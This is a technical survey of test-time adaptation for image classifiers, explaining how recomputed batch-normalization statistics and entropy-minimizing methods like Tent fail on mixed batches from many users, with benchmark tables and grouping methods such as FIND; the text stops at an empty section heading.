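# Test-time adaptation when the test data change abruptly between users

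## How a deployed model is adapted on unlabelled data

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a machine-learning model after deployment, using only the inputs it has to make predictions on, without their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most of it assumes that inputs arriving around the same time resemble one another, as pictures from a camera in fog do. The inputs to a cloud service with many users lack this similarity, since one request may be a photo of a foggy street and the next a pencil drawing.

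### Shifts between training and use

Take a car whose vision system learned from footage shot in clear weather. On a foggy morning the same vehicles and pedestrians pass in front of the camera, but the picture is pale and flat, and the system makes more mistakes. This is covariate shift: the inputs $x$ change in distribution while the relation between an input and its label $y$ stays the same. With $s$ for the source (training) data and $t$ for the target (test) data,

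$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x).$$

In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change while each class looks the same, so that $p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$ but $p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, give the example of a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then deployed in a region where the disease is common. Label shift can easily coincide with a change in how the inputs look, as when a phone's camera adds its own blur and its owner photographs mostly dogs.

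A set of inputs that share one distribution is a domain. The foggy footage is one, and so are the pictures from that phone.

Engineers have several ways of preparing for a new domain, and they differ mainly in when the target data turn up. In domain adaptation the developer already holds unlabelled target data during training and trains on them together with the labelled source data. Domain generalization does without target data: the developer trains on one or more source domains, hopes that what the model learns will carry over, and leaves the model frozen from then on. Test-time adaptation begins with the finished source model, meaning the model as trained, before any adjustment on test data, and changes it as the test inputs arrive. It needs no source data at that point. This matters where the training set is private, as Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time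 Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, point out for medical records. (Test-time augmentation has the same initials and is something else. It typically averages a model's predictions over altered copies of one input and leaves the model alone.)

### Recomputing the normalization statistics

The simplest form of adaptation involves no learning at all. It exploits a layer that most image classifiers of the 2010s contain, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Inside a network, each channel of a layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers that the next layer takes as input. For one channel, over a batch of $N$ images with activation maps of height $H$ and width $W$, the layer computes a mean and a variance, and standardizes:

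$$\mu = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}(x_{nhw}-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The layer then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which the network learns in training like any other weights:

$$y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta.$$

During training, the normalization statistics (the means and variances) come from the current batch. For deployment, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced them with fixed values estimated from the training data so that each prediction would depend only on its own input.

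Under covariate shift, the stored mean and standard deviation are wrong. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog changes these to 5 and 0.5. An activation of 5.5 is then only one standard deviation above the mean for foggy images. Normalizing it with the stored statistics gives 3.5, a value that later layers rarely received in training, while using statistics recomputed from the foggy batch gives 1.

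Two groups tested this repair in 2020. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) noted in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that deployed systems already collect requests into batches, because graphics processors run efficiently only on many examples together. The system can therefore look at the whole batch for some milliseconds before the predictions are due, and recomputing the statistics then takes one changed line of code. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured the gain on artificially corrupted photographs in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classified 39.2% of them correctly with its stored statistics and 50.7% with statistics from the corrupted images. Statistics from roughly eight images were enough to beat the unadapted network, and the benefit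 levelled off at 16 to 32 images.

For smaller batches they blended old and new,

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N_0}{N_0+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N_0+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and likewise for the variance, where $n$ is the number of test images and $N_0$ says how many images' worth of trust the training statistics deserve. With $N_0 = 16$ even a single test image helped.

Recomputing normalization statistics has limits unrelated to which users send the images. A large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images performed slightly worse when Schneider and colleagues recomputed its statistics. Nado and colleagues also found mixed results with pre-trained networks, and weaker results on natural shifts than on synthetic corruptions.

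### One step of Tent

Tent, short for test entropy, adds learning to this. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) restricts the method to the source model's parameters and the unlabelled test inputs, since a company may ship a model without its training data. Most later methods either extend Tent or are compared with it, so one step is described in full below.

As a batch of $B$ images passes through the network, every normalization layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that batch, as above. Tent discards the stored training statistics. The network then assigns each image a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$, and the system predicts the most probable class for each image.

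Next comes the training signal. With no labels to compare against, Tent uses the entropy of each prediction,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

which measures how spread out the probabilities are. A two-class prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has entropy 0.69 (with natural logarithms), one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33, and complete certainty has 0. Tent averages the entropy over the batch and takes a gradient step that lowers it, with learning rate $\alpha$:

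$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \gamma}\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p^{(i)}), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p^{(i)}).$$

Wang and colleagues update only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. When they updated the whole network instead, it never did better than the source model. On ImageNet they used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025.

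Wang and colleagues give two reasons to treat confidence as a proxy for correctness. On corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. These relationships are loose, however. Across 75 kinds of corruption, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the supervised loss was only 0.22.

A little calculus shows what the step does to a single prediction. Let $z_c$ be the raw score that the network gives class $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities. Then

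$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -p_c\,(\log p_c + H),$$

so a step downhill favours every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and disfavours the others. For the prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 the threshold is about 0.72, and the leading class gains. The leading class is never on the losing side, whether or not it is the right one. For a single image the objective even has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class already in front. Wang and colleagues guard against this by making all the images in a batch share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so that no image can have its own way. The guard is not complete, since a model that gives one class for every input (the failure known as collapse) also has very low entropy.

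Tent's results were strong enough to start a line of research. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, the source model's error was 59.5%. Recomputing the statistics lowered it to 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. But when a model trained on clean handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This would be expected, because Tent makes the model's predictions more confident and most of them were already wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists Tent's assumption that confident predictions are usually correct as the trade-off for its simplicity.

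### Keeping the update or throwing it away

In online adaptation, the system keeps the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ after the step, and the next batch starts from them. In episodic adaptation, the system restores the source model after each input or batch, so no prediction depends on what earlier users sent.

Tent runs online by default. It predicts on each batch before updating, which saves a second pass through the network but means that an update cannot help the batch that produced it. The whole gain from 49.9% to 44.0% must therefore come from updates made on earlier batches. An episodic version of the same procedure would lose that gain and keep only the recomputed statistics. To benefit from its own update, an episodic system has to run the batch through the network again, which takes more time.

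Episodic adaptation also has to learn everything from one batch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing entropy on a single image doesn't work for classification. It did work for segmentation of street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and so makes many predictions per image. Ten episodic steps on each image gave an overlap score of 36.4%, compared with 28.8% for the source model.

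Online adaptation accumulates evidence as inputs arrive, so early inputs benefit less than later ones. In a test that moved from house numbers to handwritten digits, the source model had an error of 18.2%, and one online pass of Tent reduced it to 12.5%. When Tent made its predictions only after finishing the pass, the error was 10.0%. Over a long run of similar inputs, the early disadvantage becomes negligible and online adaptation is the natural choice. Episodic adaptation gives up the accumulated gain, but a bad update affects only the batch that caused it, whereas online adaptation would carry it over to the next user.

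### The test sets

Nearly all experiments in this field use altered or unusual versions of two collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which in its usual form has larger images in 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Images | Classes | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 per corruption and severity | 10 | synthetic corruption |
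| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 | synthetic corruption |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | ordinary photographs that fool a classifier |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made the two sets ending in C for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by using algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption to existing test images. There are three types of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four that the paper classes as digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type is applied at severity 1 to 5, which makes 75 combinations. The corruptions change the images but not their labels, so this is covariate shift by construction, and the class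 frequencies stay the same. Many papers report only severity 5. Others give the mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an old network, so ResNet-50's score of 76.7 does not mean that it misclassifies 76.7% of images.

The other three sets change more than the surface of the picture. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, origami, tattoos, embroidery and the like, mostly from Flickr. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch. The team searched for images using "sketch of" followed by each class name, then cleaned the results by hand.

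Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-A has no blur or style common to its images. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of photographs and kept only those that ResNet-50 got wrong. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed that filter and 80 made the final selection. The images share only their difficulty, so it is not obvious what a new mean and variance could correct.

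### What each step takes for granted

Every part of the procedure depends on an assumption about where the inputs come from. Ioffe and Szegedy state that standardized activations have mean 0 and variance 1 if the elements of each batch come from the same distribution. Nado and colleagues formally assume that all test examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. If a batch mixes domains, its mean and variance may not match those of any one domain.

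The gradient step also needs the images in a batch to be alike, because it makes one change to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for all of them. Keeping that change makes sense only if the next batch resembles this one. Schneider and colleagues defend this assumption with examples where it clearly holds, such as dirt that stays on a factory camera from one picture to the next, or a car that remains in a sandstorm for a while. In their experiments, every batch contained a single corruption at a single severity, so the gains they report were measured only under that condition.

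On a shared server, each batch contains the requests that users happened to send within the same few milliseconds, so there is no counterpart to the sandstorm.

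## Test streams that jump between users

Wu, Yue and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2021) studied test distributions that are unknown and change abruptly, as can happen when a cloud model serves completely different users. Their paper, *Domain-agnostic Test-time Adaptation by Prototypical Training with Auxiliary Data*, was written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their method trains the model on altered copies of the test images and uses additional data to guide the training.

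Not knowing which user sent an input is a separate difficulty from having the user change abruptly. A photo service whose customers log in has a record of who sent each picture, even if the sender changes with every request. An anonymous service that handles one customer at a time has no such record, but it has few changes of user to handle.

### A hidden domain for every input

The test stream is the sequence of unlabelled inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ that a deployed model receives. Behind each input $x_t$ and its unseen label $y_t$ is a domain $d_t$, which the model does not observe either:

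$$(x_t, y_t) \sim P_{d_t}(x, y).$$

An abrupt shift is a change from $d_t$ to a different $d_{t+1}$ without transition or warning.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes the test data as a mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the share from domain $d$. These shares don't specify the order in which the data arrive. Suppose two users send 500 photos each. The stream contains one abrupt shift if one user sends all their photos in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but 999 if they take turns, even though $q$ is the same in both cases.

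Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UniTTA*, put the order back with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. After an input from domain $i$, the next input comes from the same domain with probability $\alpha_i$ and from each of the other $n-1$ domains with probability $(1-\alpha_i)/(n-1)$. A run of inputs from domain $i$ then has an average length of

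$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha_i},$$

which is 10 inputs for $\alpha_i = 0.9$ and 100 for $\alpha_i = 0.99$. At $\alpha_i = 1/n$ the current domain gives no hint of the next.

In this model, a domain whose runs are five times as long as another's also supplies five times as many inputs. Real users can send many inputs without sending them in runs. To imitate such users, Du and colleagues fix the number of inputs for each domain in advance and stop drawing from a domain once it reaches that number.

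### Known users, runs and interleaved requests

What a service can do about abrupt shifts depends on what it can find out about the sender.

When every request carries an account name or a device number, the server can sort requests by sender and keep separate normalization statistics, or even separate parameters, for each. This removes most of the difficulty of abrupt shifts, because each user's own requests may be quite uniform. The remaining problem is a shortage of data. In the experiments of Schneider and colleagues, the benefit of recomputing statistics began to level off at roughly 16 images. With 1,000 equally active users, collecting 16 images from one particular user takes 16,000 requests on average, or 250 batches of 64. An account may also cover more than one domain, since its owner may have two phones.

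In other services, the sender is unknown but requests come in runs, for example when customers upload albums one after another. The system then has to detect when the domain changes and discard or set aside what it adapted for the previous customer. This works only if runs are longer than batches. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a batch of 64 contains 6.3 switches on average, so the runs are too short.

On a busy server, one customer's photos don't arrive in an unbroken run, even if the customer uploads a whole album at once. If 30 photos arrive over 30 seconds at a server that handles 100 requests per second, only one request in every hundred comes from that customer. The server processes these photos together with other people's requests in mixed batches, which are batches that contain inputs from several domains.

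How mixed such a batch is follows from a short calculation. Take 1,000 equally active users who send requests independently, and a batch of 64. The chance that a given request is not from a particular user is 0.999, so this user is missing from the whole batch with probability $0.999^{64} \approx 0.938$. The expected number of different users in the batch is therefore

$$1000\,(1 - 0.999^{64}) \approx 62.$$

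Nearly every image is the only one from its sender. Even when some users are much more active than others, a batch can still include many users. If one user sends half of all requests and the other 999 share the rest, about 32 images in the batch still come from nearly as many people.

When requests from different users are interleaved, a system can adapt to each image separately or group similar images, whoever sent them. Grouping could work because there may be far fewer domains than users. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute mixed batches to clients who upload images at different compression rates, depending on their devices and network connections. Sixty-two users might easily share four or five compression levels.

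### Streams built for experiments

Most experiments build their streams by arranging labelled test sets in some order. Six arrangements are common.

| Pattern | Arrangement | Closest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | each domain in turn, for thousands of inputs | very long runs |
| Gradual change | one domain fades into the next | one device in changing surroundings |
| Correlated labels | images of the same class arrive together | one user's habits within a run |
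| Irregular switches | domains come and go for varying periods | runs of varying length |
| Recurring domains | the same domains return again and again | returning users, in runs |
| Mixed batches | images from all domains, shuffled | interleaved requests |

None of these test streams simulates a setting where the system knows which user sent each image. The older practice of testing on one corruption at a time comes closer, since it amounts to serving one known user who sends thousands of images corrupted in the same way.

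The fixed order is the standard protocol for methods that adapt continually. According to Maharana and colleagues, each corruption lasts for 10,000 images in CIFAR-10-C and 5,000 in ImageNet-C. The changes are as abrupt as any between two users, but ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions give only 14 changes in 75,000 images. A method can do badly for several batches after each change and still have a good average. Streams that change gradually are even less like the data a shared server receives. In those that Maharana and colleagues describe, mixed batches occur only around the transitions and make up a small part of the data.

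Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, combine changing domains with correlated labels. Their example is a car that meets mostly vehicles on the highway and more pedestrians in town. They control the correlation with a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a whole into random shares. The smaller its parameter $\delta$, the more unequal the shares tend to be. They set $\delta = 0.1$, which makes images of the same class cluster strongly in time.

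Relying on such clustering can raise or lower accuracy. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) uses previous predictions to help make the next one. On a stream of CIFAR-10 images in which the class repeated with probability 0.98, this raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, averaged over five base methods, but it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on images in random order. A safeguard that checks whether the order has any predictive value cut the loss to 0.15 points, but it also cut the gain to 6.4. On a shared server, the requests just before a user's photo usually come from other users, so the random-order result is more relevant.

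*DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) models irregular switches by applying the Dirichlet distribution to domains instead of classes. Its example is a car on a mountain highway that passes through sunshine, tunnels, fog and sudden showers. Again, a small $\delta$ gives long stretches of one domain, and a larger one gives faster and less predictable switching. Changing only the order of the corruptions raised the ImageNet-C error of ViDA, an earlier adaptation method, from 43.4% in fixed order to 52.1% with irregular switches at $\delta = 1$. The problem statement still assumes that all images in a batch share a domain, so it describes rapidly changing runs of single domains rather than interleaved requests.

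Test domains can also recur. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, give the example of a surveillance camera that goes through the same lighting conditions every day, and they simulate this by running through CIFAR-10-C 20 times. A service's customers also come back. When domains recur, a system can reuse its earlier adaptations, and researchers can see damage that builds up too slowly to show in a single pass.

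Only mixed batches reproduce what a busy server receives. Researchers usually make them by shuffling the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C together, as *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) still does. A batch of 64 then contains nearly all 15 corruptions, with about four images of each. The example with 1,000 users had only about one image per user. If every user is a separate domain, the benchmark is therefore too easy for methods that look for groups.

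Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) motivate *MoETTA* with concurrent requests from different devices and test it on a broader mixture of images. Their "potpourri" test set adds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch to the corruptions, and "potpourri+" also includes ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adding ordinary photographs is sensible because many customers of a real service presumably send pictures that the source model already handles well, and adaptation should not make the model worse on them.

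### Users differ in what they photograph

Users differ in how often each class appears in their data as well as in how their pictures look, whereas corruption benchmarks vary only the look. One WILDS dataset comes from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal walks past. Koh and colleagues note that the cameras differ in lighting, background and how often each species appears. Kim and colleagues found similar variety in the posts of 150 Twitter users. Some tended to follow one positive post with another, while others were persistently negative, and no average profile represented the group.

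These differences can change which answer is right. Suppose that users differ only by label shift, with class frequencies $p_u(y)$ for user $u$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_u(y \mid x) \propto p_u(y)\, p(x \mid y).$$

Suppose a blurry photo fits "husky" and "wolf" equally well. If it comes from a dog owner who photographs 99 huskies for every wolf, it shows a husky with probability 0.99. If it comes from a park ranger who photographs nine wolves for every husky, it shows a wolf with probability 0.9. A model that receives only the photo has to give both people the same answer.

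Covariate shift excludes this situation because it assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Yet *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, reports that the large majority of methods deal with covariate shift. The 36 scenarios of UniTTA vary the class frequencies but treat domain and class as independent, so every domain has the same mix of classes. Du and colleagues mention class patterns that depend on the domain as a possible extension.

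In handwriting, the same character can look different from one user to the next. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) shows a character that could be a "2" or an "a", depending on who wrote it. The paper's model, trained on data grouped by writer, misclassified it as "2" when it had two unlabelled characters to adapt to, but correctly classified it as "a" when it had 50 from the same writer. In a mixed batch, 50 characters would come from almost 50 different people.

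### How well corruptions stand in for users

In the same paper, adapting to new writers improved accuracy much less than adapting to image corruptions. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues recomputed the normalization statistics on batches that each came from a single writer, using 35 writers who were not in the training data. Average accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.1%. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the same procedure raised accuracy from 69.8% to 79.4%.

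Two results weaken this contrast. On Tiny ImageNet-C, another set of corrupted images, the gain was only 1.4 points, and accuracy for the worst-served writer rose 4 points, from 62.9% to 66.9%. Still, an engineer who had seen only the CIFAR-10-C result would expect far too much from this method on handwriting.

Other comparisons agree, though they concern natural shifts in general, not users in particular. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) covers 13 methods and five datasets and reports that recomputed statistics and the methods built on them do less well on natural shifts than on corruptions. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It finds that methods that adapt normalization layers are less competitive on natural shifts and much stronger on corruptions, so the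 ranking of methods also changes. A service that relies on a corruption benchmark could therefore choose the wrong method as well as overestimate the gain.

However, real users are not necessarily the harder test. Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the shift clearly lowers accuracy and left out others where it did not, including Yelp reviews divided by user. The datasets they kept show that shifts between people and places can lower accuracy, but not how large such shifts typically are.

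Four of them have domains that resemble the users of a service:

| Dataset in WILDS | Task | Domain | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | identify animal species | camera | 323 | 203,029 |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumours in tissue | hospital | 5 | 455,954 |
| Amazon | judge sentiment of reviews | reviewer | 2,586 | 539,502 |
| Py150 | complete program code | code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 |

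The average number of examples per domain ranges from 18 for a repository to 209 for a reviewer and about 91,000 for a hospital. A method that needs thousands of inputs to stabilize could work on a hospital's data but not on a repository's.

Wearable sensors and phones record events in the order they happened. *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) treats each person in the datasets HARTH and CAPTURE-24 as a separate domain and keeps the recordings in chronological order. Kim and colleagues also use HARTH, as well as sleep recordings, camera traps and Twitter timelines, with one stream per person or camera. They test on the users and cameras with the longest streams, which is reasonable for studying order but leaves out occasional users who send only a few pictures.

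*EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognizing emotions from phones and wearables, includes tests on people who are not in the training data and on whole rounds of data collection with different participants and devices. A drop in accuracy between rounds is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the sensing, protocol and labelling changed along with the participants.

In the wearable and Twitter experiments, each stream belongs to one person, which suits known users and long runs. The mixed-batch experiments interleave corruptions, sketches and other variants of ImageNet, and involve no real users. Researchers could combine the two approaches using existing data, for example by drawing reviews or camera-trap photos from hundreds of sources at once and filling each batch in order of arrival.

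## Why shared normalization statistics fail on mixed batches

When a system recomputes normalization statistics at test time, it calculates one mean and one variance per channel for the whole batch, even if the images come from different users. If the users' images differ enough, that mean and variance can be wrong for every user.

### Two users in one batch

Suppose that users A and B each contribute half of a batch. In one channel, A's activations have mean +2 and B's have mean −2, and both have variance 1. The pooled mean is 0. The pooled variance is the average variance within each user plus the variance between their means:

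$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1+1}{2} + \frac{2^2+(-2)^2}{2} = 5.$$

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of activations from two users. User A's have mean 2 and variance 1, and user B's have mean −2 and variance 1. The whole batch has mean 0 and variance 5, so the normalization layer subtracts 0 and divides by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. User A's activations then have mean +0.89 and variance 0.2, and user B's have mean −0.89 and variance 0.2. If the layer normalized each user separately, both would have mean 0 and variance 1, which is what the later layers received in training.

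A and B are still as far apart as before, relative to the spread of each user's own images. The next operation in a ResNet usually sets negative values to zero. If the activations follow normal distributions and the layer's learned scale and shift are 1 and 0, normalizing each user's images separately would leave about half of each user's activations above zero. With the pooled statistics, 98% of A's activations stay above zero but only 2% of B's do, so the channel carries almost no information about what B's photos show.

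Tent's adjustable scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ can't undo this, because both users share them. A scale of 2.24 would bring each user's variance back to 1 but would also put the means back at +2 and −2. A shift would move both means by the same amount, leaving them just as far apart.

With any number of domains, where domain $k$ supplies a share $q_k$ of the batch, the pooled statistics are

$$\mu = \sum_k q_k \mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_k q_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k q_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2.$$

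Unequal shares are worse for the minority user. If A sends 90% of the images, the pooled mean is 1.6 and the variance is 2.44. Normalization then puts user A's mean at +0.26 and user B's at −2.3. With the stored source statistics of mean 0 and variance 1, B's mean would have been −2, so adaptation has moved it further from 0, the mean the network requires. B's result also depends on who else sends a request in the same few milliseconds, which a malicious sender could exploit.

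Pooled statistics remove the part of the shift that users share. If the two means were 6 and 2 instead, the pooled mean would be 4, and subtracting it would remove most of the shift from a source mean of 0. Recomputing the statistics on a mixed batch can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much of the shift the users share.

### How much accuracy mixing costs

Jiang and colleagues measured this with ResNet-50, batches of 64 images and the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5. They built three streams. In CrossMix, every batch contains images from many corruptions. In Shuffle, mixed batches alternate with batches of a single corruption. In Random, the number of corruptions in each batch varies randomly. They also ran a static test, in which each corruption lasts a long time and no batch mixes corruptions.

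FIND (feature-based instance neighbour discovery) is the paper's own method, and α-BN is an older method that blends source and batch statistics. Their accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent, was:

| Method | Static | Random | Shuffle | CrossMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | – | 25.93 | 25.80 | 25.64 |
| Batch statistics | 27.97 | 22.99 | 23.35 | 18.72 |
| Tent | 28.25 | 23.15 | 23.78 | 18.45 |
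| α-BN | 29.64 | 27.57 | 27.78 | 21.92 |
| FIND | 31.78 | 30.12 | 30.00 | 29.21 |

On CrossMix, normalizing with batch statistics scores 9 points lower than on the static test and 7 points lower than the source model. Tent scores almost the same as batch statistics alone. The full drop occurs without any updates, so it cannot be explained by the conflicting updates that images from different domains can produce in Tent.

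The result does not hold for every test set. Under CrossMix, batch statistics still raised accuracy from 57.39% to 61.96% on CIFAR-10-C and from 28.59% to 32.12% on CIFAR-100-C, its 100-class counterpart. The starting network may matter too. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C at the same severity for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization and no adaptation. A source model that already reaches 25.64% on corrupted images is harder to improve on. However, Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with EfficientViT, a more recent network that also uses batch normalization. Its accuracy was 26.05% for the source model, 20.06% with batch statistics and 29.23% with FIND.

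The damage doesn't require 15 domains. With only six corruptions in the mix, the source model had an accuracy of 16.21% and batch statistics 7.39%, a slightly larger gap than with all 15. (Both figures are low because the six corruptions are harder than average.)

### Grouping similar images inside each layer

FIND splits the batch into groups of similar images and computes statistics for each group. It does this anew in every normalization layer. For image $i$, it averages each channel over all positions in the image, which gives a vector of channel means $m_i$. It compares two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

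$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i\rVert\,\lVert m_j\rVert},$$

and finds each image's nearest neighbour. Then it links two images if one is the other's nearest neighbour or if both have the same nearest neighbour. Any images that a chain of links connects form a group. Say images 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, 3 is closest to 2, and 4 and 5 are closest to each other. The groups are then {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

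FIND doesn't use the group's statistics as they are. It blends them with the source statistics,

$$\bar\mu_g = \alpha\mu_s + (1-\alpha)\mu_g, \qquad \bar\sigma_g^2 = \alpha\sigma_s^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_g^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$, so four fifths of the weight stays on the training data. If the grouping separated users A and B perfectly, A's activations would end up at +1.6 with variance 1, compared with +2 for an unadapted model. The correction is modest, but it points in the right direction for each user and doesn't squeeze the activations together.

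On CIFAR-100-C under CrossMix, blending the source and group statistics gave 39.75% accuracy, compared with 28.59% for the source statistics alone and 18.90% for the group statistics alone. Small groups contain few classes, so their means reflect the images' content as well as their style. In a test with 15 corruptions and 10 classes, Jiang and colleagues found about 15 groups in the middle layers but closer to 10 in the deepest layers. These deepest-layer groups probably correspond to classes, and subtracting each class's own mean would erase the differences between classes that the classifier relies on.

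The method of grouping matters as well. When Jiang and colleagues replaced theirs with each of seven standard clustering algorithms, accuracy on ImageNet-C was between 24.7% and 26.7%, about the same as with no adaptation. FIND's latency was 0.21 seconds, compared with 0.07 for plain batch statistics and 0.17 for Tent, but it needed only about a quarter of Tent's memory because it computes no gradients. A faster variant, FIND*, uses the first ten batches to identify layers whose statistics differ little from the source, and stops grouping in those layers. It took 0.15 seconds and was slightly more accurate than FIND under CrossMix, at 30.33%.

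The paper's abstract reports a 30% improvement, which its introduction describes as a gain over the state of the art. The largest difference in the main table is 27.8 percentage points, on CIFAR-10-C, over RoTTA, the weakest method there. Averaged over all streams and test sets, FIND scored 47.87% and the best competitor, α-BN, scored 43.98%, a gain of 3.9 points, or 9% in relative terms. The 30% figure matches the relative gain of FIND*, which averaged 48.50%, over the source model, which averaged 37.25%. On ImageNet-C under CrossMix, FIND scored 3.6 points higher than no adaptation.

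On a shared server, a photo may be the only one in the batch from its domain. FIND groups every image with its nearest neighbour, so it computes this photo's statistics together with those of an image from another domain. The heavy weight on the source statistics limits the harm, but the photo gets no benefit from grouping.

### Grouping by texture and by memory

Su, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of grouping in a simpler experiment, reported in *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams*. They recomputed normalization statistics on mixed corruptions, either over the whole batch or separately for each cluster of images. Using separate statistics for each cluster lowered the error from 33.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR-10-C, from 45.8% to 43.2% on CIFAR-100-C and from 82.5% to 77.6% on ImageNet-C.

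Their clusters come from the images themselves, before the network processes them. A Fourier transform breaks each image down into coarse and fine patterns. The method discards the coarse ones and clusters the images by the strength of the fine ones, which noise, blur and compression all alter. In tissue images from five hospitals, fine detail separated the hospitals clearly, whereas the features of a pre-trained network overlapped. Two users whose photos differ mainly in lighting would be harder to tell apart, since illumination belongs to the coarse patterns. (The full method goes on to adapt a separate copy of the model to each cluster.)

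*Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2024) introduces UnMix-TNS, which, despite its name, is mainly meant for batches that are too uniform. If someone uploads 64 photos of dogs, the batch mean partly reflects what dog photos have in common, and subtracting it removes evidence that the photos show dogs. UnMix-TNS therefore keeps $K$ sets of means and variances in each layer. They start as random variations on the source statistics, and each new image mostly updates the sets that resemble it, so the sets retain information about other kinds of images during a long run of dogs. To normalize an image, the layer combines the image's own statistics with all $K$ sets, which approximates the statistics of a well-shuffled batch.

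That is the correct target for classes within one domain, but not for different users. If two sets settled at +2 and −2 with variance 1, combining them equally would again give mean 0 and variance 5, and only the image's own contribution would still distinguish A from B. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method primarily for mixed domains, although they report some benefit there. *Adaptive Test-Time Learning Under Domain Shift*, a doctoral thesis (Tomar, 2025), uses the technique for data that change gradually and arrive in correlated order. For domain-specific adaptation, it uses a different framework that clusters images by style.

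### Blending without grouping

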